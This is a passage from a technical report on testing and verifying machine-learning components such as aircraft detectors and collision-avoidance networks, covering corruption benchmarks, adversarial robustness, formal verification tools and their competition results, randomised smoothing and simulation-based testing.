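Next, testers set the strength of each disturbance. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), which European space agencies and companies wrote for their own projects, notes that instruments often already have expected and worst-case noise models, and that sensors become noisier with age. Fog strength is harder to set, because a level of 3 out of 5 in image software can't be converted to visibility in metres without comparing the results with real photographs.

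The ISO/IEC draft requires testers to set and justify the pass mark before the test. For stability, they might allow the detector's reported position to move by five pixels. For robustness, they might accept the detector missing 5% of aircraft in light fog.

Applying six disturbances at five strengths each to 15,000 test images produces 450,000 images. These can keep their original labels because a disturbance such as fog does not change the aircraft's position, although very dense fog can hide the aircraft completely and make the label unfair. Testing every pair of disturbances as well would add 5.6 million images, so the draft calls for only meaningful combinations.

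How a test with perturbed inputs is scored depends on the requirement. Suppose a detector misses the aircraft in 2% of clean images and in 2% of the same images after noise is added. The miss rate has not risen, but if the misses occur in different images, the output has changed in 4% of them. Comparing the miss rates gives evidence about robustness to noise, while comparing the outputs image by image gives evidence about stability.

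Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, measure stability with short sequences in which an image gradually shifts, tilts or brightens. Their flip probability is the share of steps at which the classifier's answer changes:

FP = (number of changes between neighbouring frames) / (number of neighbouring pairs)

If a classifier's prediction changes three times in a sequence of 31 frames, its flip probability is 10%. A classifier that never changes its prediction has a flip probability of zero, even if all its predictions are wrong.

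Testers can measure how often the component raises an alert on inputs outside the ODD, and how often it raises a false alert on ordinary inputs. ECSS also recommends running the inputs outside the ODD through the complete system to see whether the backup functions can handle them.

### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing makes use of unlabelled frames from test flights by checking a relation between two outputs instead of comparing one output with a label. If T is a change to the input and S the change that should follow in the output, the relation is:

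f(T(x)) = S(f(x))

When testers mirror an image from left to right, for example, the detector should report the same aircraft at the mirrored position. For slight noise, S leaves the output unchanged, so the stability test above is the simplest case. Some relations only limit how the output may change. In an example from the ISO/IEC draft, testers add a positive phrase to a text, and a program that rates the text's mood should not become much less confident that the text is positive.

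A violation of the relation proves that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but not which one. If the relation holds, both outputs may still be wrong. For example, a detector that misses a white aircraft in haze will probably miss it in the mirrored image too.

The relation also has to be true of the task. For example, where the rules of the air tell both pilots in a head-on encounter to turn right, a collision-avoidance network should not give mirrored advice in a mirrored encounter, because that would send one of them the wrong way. Somebody who knows the application therefore has to check every relation, much as labellers check images.

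### Corruption benchmarks

Researchers have standardised these tests so that they can compare models. ImageNet-C, also by Hendrycks and Dietterich, applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, including noise, blur, snow, fog and compression, each at five strengths. Because some corruptions are harder than others, the benchmark divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. With E(s, c) for the error under corruption c at strength s, the corruption error is:

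CE = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c), summed over the five strengths

A second version subtracts each model's error on clean images before taking the ratio. Suppose an old network is wrong on 40% of clean images and 80% of foggy ones, and a new network on 20% and 60%. The new network's corruption error is 60/80, or 75%, which looks like an improvement in handling fog. Its relative corruption error is (60 − 20)/(80 − 40), or 100%, because fog adds 40 percentage points to each network's error.

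Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar result with real networks. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, the error on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and the mean corruption error fell from 100% to 76.7%, but the relative mean corruption error did not improve.

Later models did improve. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) reports that a ResNet-50 fell from 80.1% accuracy on clean images to 44.3% on images with artificial snow, while DINOv2, a model trained on a much larger collection of images, fell only from 84.5% to 67.2%. *DINOv3* (2025) reports ImageNet-C scores, where lower is better, of 24.1 for DINOv2 and 19.6 for its successor, DINOv3.

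It is now less clear what these scores measure. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, note that large collections of web images already contain blur, noise and compression errors, so a model trained on them has already been trained on most of the benchmark's corruptions. They designed six distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as rebuilding an image as a mosaic of other pictures or cutting it into bent vertical lines. On a 16-class task, one large model scored 99.8% on clean images, but 45.2% on mosaics and 24.6% on images covered with stickers.

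When the researchers then trained this model on other images with the same six distortions, its average score across them rose from about 57% to 88%. An applicant who trains a detector on the fog used in the test will likewise get a good score that is little evidence of how the detector performs in unfamiliar conditions. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training a model on one type of blur was not enough for it to handle even other types of blur. Testers therefore need to keep some types of disturbance out of the training data, just as they keep back test images.

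Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions, reversing results from a few years earlier. But the models made different mistakes from people, so engineers cannot reliably judge by eye which images a model will get wrong.

### Searching for the worst input

Tests with random noise estimate how often noise causes an error. If 3,000 random noise patterns leave the output for an image unchanged, the formula for tests without failures gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such patterns would change the output. This is useful evidence about sensor noise, but it does not establish that the LM-12 formula holds, because that formula covers every disturbance smaller than δ, including those an attacker would choose deliberately.

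A worst-case search looks for the most harmful input within a set distance ε of the original. If y is the right answer and L measures how wrong an output is, the search tries to solve:

maximise L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The distance is often measured as the largest change to any single colour value. The search calculates how L responds to a small change in each value, moves all the values in the direction that increases L, and repeats this while staying within the limit. If the model's output for the altered input is wrong, that input is an adversarial example.

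A short calculation shows why random noise misses such inputs. Suppose the detector reports an aircraft when a score is high enough, and the score changes almost linearly near the image. If gᵢ is the slope for input value i, and each value may move up or down by ε, the search can choose the harmful direction every time and lower the score by:

ε · Σ |gᵢ|

With random directions, most of the effects cancel out. The typical change is only:

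ε · √(Σ gᵢ²)

If all d slopes are equally steep, a search for the worst case changes the output √d times as much as typical noise does. For a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, the factor is about 2.2, and on average one random trial in 32 picks the worst combination of directions. For an image with six million values, the factor is about 2,450. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that random directions produce at least a fraction t of the worst-case change is at most e^(−t²d/2). For the image, with t = 1%, this bound is e^(−300), or less than 1 in 10^130, so no feasible number of noise tests would find an input that produces even 1% of the worst-case change.

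The factor is smaller when the slopes differ in size, and the linear approximation holds only near the image. Still, *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites a proof that a network can be robust to random noise but vulnerable to attacks.

### Defences that failed under stronger attacks

A search for inputs that fool a network may find nothing because the network is robust or because the search is poor, and researchers have often confused the two. One defence, for example, rounded the input values before they reached the network. Rounding makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so a gradient-based search has no direction to follow, even though images that fool the network still exist.

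In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on gradients that attackers could not use directly. They broke six of these completely and one partly, in some cases by replacing a rounding step with a smooth substitute when calculating the gradients. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences, even though their inventors had tried to attack each one with methods adapted to it.

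Some guidance is out of date. The ECSS handbook still lists gradient masking (hiding the slopes) and defensive distillation as possible remedies, although Carlini and Wagner had broken defensive distillation by 2017.

The strength of the search also affects the score of a network that does have some robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) includes these results for one defended network on CIFAR-10:

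| Search | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.4% |
| One step | 60.4% |
| 20 steps | 52.7% |
| 100 steps | 51.1% |
| AutoAttack | 48.1% |

AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no manual tuning. The ISO/IEC draft lists both the one-step and repeated methods as ways to measure adversarial robustness. An applicant who used only the one-step method would overstate this network's accuracy under attack by at least 12 points.

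RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests all its models with AutoAttack to make results comparable. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compares them with ordinary models, which have no defence. In July 2026, the most robust models stood as follows:

| Dataset | Largest change per colour value | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary model, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
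| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

Changes of this size are barely visible, but they make the best defended model misclassify a quarter of CIFAR-10 images. Defending a model also lowers its accuracy on clean images. Part of the difference in the last two columns comes from comparing different types of network. When Bunzel compared 184 defended models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar type, the defended models were still 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate on average, depending on the benchmark. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so more recent networks may do better.

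Even these scores are upper limits on robustness. RobustBench invites attacks designed for individual models, because developers may have adapted their defences to AutoAttack. *Auto-ART* (2026), which tests ten of the leaderboard's models, argues for several distance measures because a single one can hide a model's worst failures. None of these measures covers a sticker on an aircraft's fuselage, which changes a few pixels by a large amount.

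### From artificial to natural conditions

Artificial fog is easy to produce, but the detector will have to work in real fog. Researchers study natural distribution shift using unaltered data from new places or sources. WILDS, a collection that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, contains ten such datasets. In one of them, networks that detect tumours in tissue images were 93.2% accurate on images from hospitals in the training data and 70.3% accurate on images from a new hospital.

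Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, examined whether artificial tests predict such results. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Because a better model tends to score higher on every test, they first worked out what score to expect from a model's ordinary accuracy. With acc₁ for accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ for accuracy on the new one, and β for the trend among models without special robustness training, effective robustness is:

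ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

If ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test set usually score 68% on the new one, a model that scores 80% on the standard set and 71% on the new one has an effective robustness of three percentage points.

On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, effective robustness had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks. Training on much more data sometimes helped, by up to 2.1 points among the more accurate models, but one model trained on 300 million images showed no gain.

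A test with video is closer to the aircraft detector's task. Taori and colleagues scored each model on its worst frame among near-identical neighbours. On one dataset, models trained to resist attacks scored 6.7 points higher than their ordinary accuracy would predict. But their ordinary accuracy was so much lower that the ResNet-50 models trained this way still scored 8.5 points less on these frames than the undefended ResNet-50, which would have been the better choice for a manufacturer.

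A later study, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025), is more favourable to artificial tests. It examined models that assign every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road or pedestrian, and compared their scores under artificial corruption with their scores on photographs taken in bad weather and at night.

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
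|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | Average of all conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute overall. This does not contradict the 2020 results, because Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, and a generally better model will score higher under both artificial corruptions and real conditions. The low correlation for night is unsurprising, since the brightness corruption makes images lighter. The poor result for fog matters more for aviation. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a corruption named after a weather condition is not necessarily a realistic test of it.

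Even a correlation of 0.87 only helps a manufacturer choose between models. It does not give the error rate in real snow, which an applicant needs for LM-13. To estimate that rate, developers have to collect at least some images in real snow and check how closely the results on artificial images match the results on real ones.

Natural robustness has improved considerably since 2020. A classifier built on DINOv3 correctly labels 86.9% of ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings, it scores 79.0%, compared with 66.4% for DINOv2. But on the rebuilt ImageNet test set it scores 81.4%, 7.0 points less than on the original validation images. This gap was 7.5 points for the best model in the 2020 study, so it has hardly narrowed even though accuracy has risen.

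### Rewording a prompt

For language models, disturbances include typing errors and changes in wording or layout. The ISO/IEC draft suggests swapping neighbouring characters or adding a random web address to a social media post, then checking that the output stays the same. These are metamorphic tests and need no labels.

Small changes in a prompt's layout can have large effects on a model's accuracy. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues varied details such as punctuation and spacing in prompts that contained a few worked examples. The accuracy of Llama 2 13B, now a very old model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats.

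Some of this variation comes from the scoring. If the scoring program accepts only the letter B, the answer "It is the second option" counts as wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven language models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They attributed much of the variation to rigid answer matching and similar scoring methods. The variation shrank substantially when another language model judged the answers.

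The different phrasing may be harmless if a person reads the answer, but if other software can only process the letter B, the component has failed even though its answer was correct in substance. Either way, testers should choose the prompt wordings in advance and report the worst result as well as the average, because picking the best of 12 templates inflates the score.

### Failed and passed tests

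A claim of robustness covers every input in some region, so a single counterexample disproves it. The counterexample must lie within that region and be correctly labelled. An image in which fog completely hides the aircraft does not count, because the label "aircraft" no longer matches what the image shows.

Passing tests cannot prove the claim for a camera image, because there are far too many images within even a small distance of the original to test them all. A search with 1,000 steps checks only 1,000 of them. Such a search is far more likely to find errors than random sampling, but it can still miss some. On the defended CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack found errors that 100 steps of a simpler search had missed.

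Passing an adversarial test shows only that the search found no counterexample. The strength of this evidence depends on the search, so testers need to report the attack, the number of steps, the distance limit and any adaptation of the attack to the model. Ruling out counterexamples requires a proof that covers every input within the distance limit.

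## Mathematical proof over regions of inputs

To prove a property for every input in a region, a verification tool follows the whole region through the network's arithmetic and works out which outputs are possible, rather than running the network on each input in turn. If none of these outputs violates the requirement, the region contains no counterexample.

### Stating the property

The tool needs the requirement as a formula. The most common one is local robustness. Suppose a classifier computes a score f_j for each class j and chooses the class with the highest score, and suppose it correctly assigns the input x to class c. It is locally robust at x for disturbances up to δ if:

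f_c(x′) − f_j(x′) > 0 for every class j ≠ c and every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for all i

The permitted inputs form a box with x at its centre. For a network with a numerical output, the formula instead limits how much the output may change, as under LM-12. Other properties describe intended behaviour and need no central point. For example, a collision-avoidance network should never report "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone.

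A tool is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Incomplete tools are usually faster but sometimes find neither.

### Bounding the output

A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show how bounds work:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At the point (1, 0.5) the output is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The output must stay positive when each input varies by up to δ.

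Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound on the value of every neuron. With δ = 0.1, the sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and the difference x₁ − x₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The output is therefore at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4. This simple arithmetic proves that the requirement holds for every one of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

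With δ = 0.3, the sum lies between 0.9 and 2.1. The difference lies between −0.1 and 1.1, which ReLU turns into 0 to 1.1. The output bounds are now −0.2 and 2.1, which are too loose to prove the property, although the true minimum is 0.4. Where x₁ is larger than x₂, x₁ cancels out and the output is 2·x₂, which is at least 0.4. Elsewhere the output is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.9. Interval bounds miss this because they assume the lowest x₁ in the first neuron and the highest x₁ in the second, although both neurons receive the same x₁.

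Linear bounds keep track of the inputs. If a neuron's sum z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l)

For the second neuron with δ = 0.3, this gives at most 0.917·(x₁ − x₂) + 0.092. The output is therefore at least 0.083·x₁ + 1.917·x₂ − 0.092. This lower bound is smallest in the box at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, where it is 0.35, so the output is positive throughout the box.

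| δ | Lower bound, intervals | Lower bound, linear | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| 0.45 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.25 | 0 |

At δ = 0.45 the requirement holds, but neither method proves it. At δ = 0.5 it is false, because x₂ = 0 gives an output of zero. A negative bound therefore does not show whether the requirement is false or true but unproved. This problem is worse in deep networks, because each layer's bounds are calculated from the loose bounds of the layer before.

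### Splitting a region into cases

When a bound is negative, complete tools divide the problem into smaller ones, a method called branch and bound. For δ = 0.3, cutting the range of x₁ in half gives two smaller boxes, and interval bounds prove that the output is at least 0.1 in each. Cutting the range of x₂ in half instead leaves one box with a bound of −0.2, so the tool would have to cut again. A tool's speed therefore depends largely on how it chooses the cuts.

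A tool can also split on a neuron. For δ = 0.45, it considers the inputs that turn the second neuron on separately from those that leave it off. In the first case the output is 2·x₂, which is at least 0.1, and in the second it is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.6. Splitting on k undecided neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ cases. For 300 neurons that is about 10^90, so the tool depends on bounds that settle many cases at once.

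Constraint solvers take a different route to the same answer. They describe each undecided neuron, with sum z and output y, by a variable a that is either 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

These conditions force y to equal z when a is 1 and to be zero when a is 0. The solver then looks for an input in the box that satisfies all the conditions and violates the requirement. If it can rule out every such input, it has proved that the requirement holds throughout the box.

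### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Katz and colleagues published one of the first practical solvers of this kind, Reluplex, in 2017. They also proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case. Reluplex starts without deciding which neurons are on and splits into cases only when necessary. Its main test used 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, and ten properties, such as the one about an intruder straight ahead.

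Those properties are now a standard benchmark of 186 combinations of network and property. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In July 2026, three tools decided all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47, so about a quarter of the checks revealed behaviour that the property was meant to rule out.

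Collins Aerospace, an equipment manufacturer, had a similar experience when it analysed a collision-avoidance network from Boeing with Marabou, a later solver (Cofer, 2023, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*). The network always turned away from the intruder when both aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, but not when an oncoming intruder was at the minimum distance.

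*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

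Results for the winner differ widely between networks:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
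| Road-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty of verification depends on more than network size. Some of the VGG-16 problems change only a single pixel, whereas the transformer set excludes every problem that a simple bound could easily solve. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The competition's transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so they are far from a modern language model.

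The overall figure of 94% also depends on the mix of problems. Nearly a third come from one set about text, in which a network with 128 hidden neurons receives 30 numbers that a language model computed from a sentence. The winner solved all 1,080 of these and 91% of the rest.

The problem closest to the aircraft detector involves a small object detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels. The tool has to prove that at least one box around the object remains under every permitted disturbance. The winning tool proved this in 66 of 72 cases. A camera image of 2,000 by 1,000 pixels has about 740 times as many inputs as one of these small images.

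### How much of a test set tools can certify

A more useful number for an applicant is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier gets right and for which a tool proves that no permitted disturbance changes the answer. Developers can raise it by including the bounds in training, so that the network learns weights that are easy to verify. One of the sets in the competition uses CIFAR-10 networks trained this way. The normal-width versions gave these results on 10,000 images:

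| Largest change per colour value | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

The best defended model on RobustBench reaches 93.6% accuracy without attack and 75.3% under attack for the same limit of 8/255. The comparison is not quite fair because this model is a much larger network, but developers evidently still give up a lot of accuracy to get networks whose robustness can be proved. The checks also take a lot of computing time. Across six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks reached the time limit, using about 35 days of computation without producing an answer.

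### Errors in the verification tools

Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one wrong or unsupported verdict. Agate returned 955 such verdicts, which its developer blames on a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, returned 94. The winner returned one, on a set whose designers had deliberately made counterexamples hard to find with the usual search methods.

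The true number of wrong proofs may be higher. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check for a proof, so they accept the verdict "holds" unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for instance, only samples the network and optimises from the most extreme outputs it finds, and its developer describes its "holds" verdicts as unsound. It still received credit for 204 of them. On one set of 21 problems about generated images, the organisers accepted nine of its "proofs", one more than for any other tool, and penalised it for two other verdicts.

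Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the winner reported 123. This could be a real advance, or some of the proofs could be wrong. The set's designers warn that it may not reveal unsound tools, because they filtered out most problems with counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported verdicts on other sets.

Ladner and colleagues want to require proofs that a separate program can check, but they describe this as a longer-term goal. Until then, an applicant can reduce the risk by using two tools that different teams have built with different methods.

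### A network that estimates the life of bearings

In *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023), EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on a network intended for aviation, which estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings from a series of sensor readings. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate. The project examined stability, robustness and monotonicity, which here means that signs of growing wear should not lengthen the estimated life.

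In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) set out to verify properties that would ideally hold for every possible series of readings. To make the problem manageable, they replaced each global property with a set of local ones around the points of the test dataset. They wrote the local properties as linear constraints and used an existing verification tool to bound the network's output. Where the bounds did not prove a property, they searched for a counterexample by simulation. They left for later work the question of how much the local properties can miss.

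Collins Aerospace also submitted three versions of the network to the competition, with 62 problems. The robustness problems vary between 2 and 16 inputs by 5% to 40%. Others shift readings in one direction, or require the estimate to stay within a given range when the inputs are within given ranges. In 2026, seven tools solved all 62 problems, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17. But 16 inputs are at most 4% of those the network receives, so the robustness proofs may not cover a fault that affects a sensor throughout the series.

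EASA and Collins Aerospace concluded that formal methods can provide evidence on stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of EASA's objectives, but named scalability as the main obstacle. Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) cite this project as an example of using formal methods as a means of compliance. Guidance documents recommend these methods both during learning and when verifying the inference model.

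### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for large image networks without analysing their weights. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out its exact form in 2019. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer. The noise in each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the network answers "aircraft" for a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than half, then no disturbance shorter than R can change the smoothed answer:

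R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the length of a disturbance is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. A disturbance of length r moves the centre of the noise. It does the most damage if the images that the network calls "aircraft" all lie on one side of a flat boundary and the disturbance leads straight towards the other side. The boundary is then σ · Φ⁻¹(p) away from the original image, and the share of "aircraft" answers falls to:

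Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

This stays above one half as long as r is smaller than R.

The formula is exact, but nobody can compute p exactly for a real network, so developers estimate it from a sample. If 3,000 noisy copies all produce the answer "aircraft", developers can be 95% confident that p is at least 0.999. With σ = 0.25, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, R is then about 0.77. If 300,000 copies all produced that answer, R would increase only to about 1.07. The guarantee is probabilistic because an unlucky sample can make p look larger than it is.

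A radius of 0.77 allows a single colour value to change by three quarters of its range. If the change is spread evenly over the six million values of a large camera image, each can change by less than a tenth of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The method also takes a lot of computation in use, since processing 3,000 copies of each of 30 images per second requires 90,000 runs of the network per second. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, which has to recognise objects through heavy noise that may hide a distant aircraft filling only a few pixels.

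### Fog, camera movement and unknown obstacles

A limit on the change in each pixel describes weather poorly. Suppose fog brightens some dark pixels by 50 steps out of 255. δ must be at least 50/255 to include this change, but the box then also contains images in which an aircraft 50 steps darker than the sky has brightened to match it and become invisible. The detector should not report an aircraft in those images, so even a good detector fails to satisfy the property.

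Developers can instead describe the disturbance with a few numbers. A simple model of fog mixes the image x with a uniform grey g:

x′ = (1 − t)·x + t·g

Placing this formula in front of the network leaves the tool with only one input to handle, the thickness t. Some problem sets in the competition use a second network to generate the images. For a system that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera, the inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 of these problems. The proof covers only images the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that these resemble real ones.

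The MetaRoom set covers camera movement. Each box contains all the images that a 3D model of a room produces as the camera moves or turns slightly. The best tools solved 99 of 100 problems, but the examples of permitted movement are 0.01 mm and 0.00025°, much less than a camera on a vibrating aircraft will move.

A proof also gives no information about a kind of obstacle the developers never thought of, such as a hang-glider, because they will not have deliberately included it in any region they defined.

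### Rounding

Many proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in the first addition, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Rounding errors in a network are usually tiny, but they can determine whether an output very close to the limit stays within it.

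In 2026, the organisers ran all counterexamples with the same software version. If an output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the result could not refute another tool's proof. The organisers acknowledge that different software could still change such borderline verdicts. PyRAT, which came third, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. An applicant can also allow for rounding by proving a slightly stronger property, such as an output above 0.001 instead of above zero, if the rounding error is known to be smaller than this margin. After converting the model for the target hardware, the applicant has to repeat the proof for the resulting inference model.

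### Proofs over the whole operating range

LM-12 covers the whole ODD, whereas local proofs cover only boxes around chosen points. With few inputs, the boxes can cover the whole input space. If each of five inputs runs from 0 to 1 and every box is 0.2 wide, 3,125 boxes are enough. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and a permitted change of 1/255, the number of boxes needed has almost 6,500 digits. Branch and bound can use larger boxes where the network behaves simply, but it still comes nowhere near covering the whole space of such images.

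In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat describes how NASA's tool Prophecy can find larger regions. It analyses a trained network, proposes rules of the form "if the input lies in this region, the output has this property", and then tries to prove them. The regions are derived from the network's behaviour, so an engineer has to work out what they mean in operation.

One set of problems in the competition requires proofs over a complete range of inputs. Its networks have two to six inputs and classify the state of a controlled system as safe or unsafe. The tool must prove that every state marked as safe is within the safety limits and leads only to other states marked as safe. The best three tools solved all 12 problems, proving this property in six and refuting it in six.

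In collision avoidance, even correct advice at every moment does not guarantee a safe encounter, because the aircraft move and the advice changes. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore examined whole encounters. They used Reluplex and a second tool, ReluVal, to bound the network's outputs and find the advice it could give in each region. From this they calculated every position the aircraft could reach next, and repeated the calculation until the encounter was over. In this way they proved the safety of networks for horizontal and for vertical manoeuvres.

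Cofer considered such evidence sufficient in principle for the most critical functions, provided that the network has only a few well-defined sensor inputs, none of them images. Julian and Kochenderfer's proofs also depend on limits on how the aircraft can move. When they relaxed those limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters and had to modify the controllers to restore the guarantee.

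## Testing in simulation

Proofs about whole encounters are feasible only for networks with a few inputs. For a camera-based detector, developers can instead simulate encounters and count how many end in a collision, without putting anyone at risk. Simulation also shows the consequences of detection errors, which tests on single images cannot. If the detector misses an aircraft, the drone flies straight on, and its next image differs from the one it would have taken after turning away.

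### The parts of a simulation

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a complete example, in which prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, were tested. Each encounter starts with positions, speeds and headings drawn from a statistical model of radar data covering the whole US airspace. A sensor model calculates the distance, direction and relative altitude that each aircraft would measure. ACAS X receives these measurements and advises the pilots. A pilot model follows the first advice after five seconds and any later advice after three. An aircraft model then updates the positions, and the loop repeats once per simulated second. The test fails if two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision.

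ACAS X is not a neural network, but the simulator treats it as a black box, so a learned component could take its place. For a camera-based detector, the sensor model would have to produce realistic images, which is much harder than computing a distance. Testers sometimes avoid this by leaving the detector out. They pass the true positions of other vehicles to the rest of the system and add random errors to imitate the detector's mistakes. The result then depends on how well those errors match the detector's real ones.

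Testers usually run the trained model on an ordinary computer first, then repeat the runs with the inference model on its target hardware. Timing can matter as much as accuracy. At a closing speed of 100 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 20 metres during a delay of a fifth of a second.

### Replayed, designed and generated scenarios

The most realistic scenarios come from recordings of real drives or flights. Replaying a recording works well for testing a detector on its own, since the images do not depend on its output. It works less well for a component that controls the vehicle. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded car behind it does not react and drives through it. The recorded camera images also stop matching the simulated car's position as soon as it leaves the original path.

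In a hand-built scenario, testers choose the situation and vary a few parameters. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, built 14 such scenarios to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. In one, another car cuts in ahead, and the tests vary the relative speed of the two cars and the distance between them. The team used 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic to find out how often each combination of speed and distance occurs. They then graded the combinations by how hard the tested car would have to brake and assigned more tests to the difficult ones.

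Liu and colleagues ran each test three times and counted any collision as a failure. A car that crashes in 10% of attempts would still have a 73% chance of passing all three runs. They report in their summary that the software passed six of the 14 scenarios, but in their main text they report eight. The 14 scenarios represent 71.5% of crashes in the urban conditions they studied, so passing every scenario would still leave more than a quarter of those crashes untested.

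In a second test, the team simulated whole trips through traffic they had modelled on recorded human driving. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The team also found in the tests that the software could stop unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then corrected.

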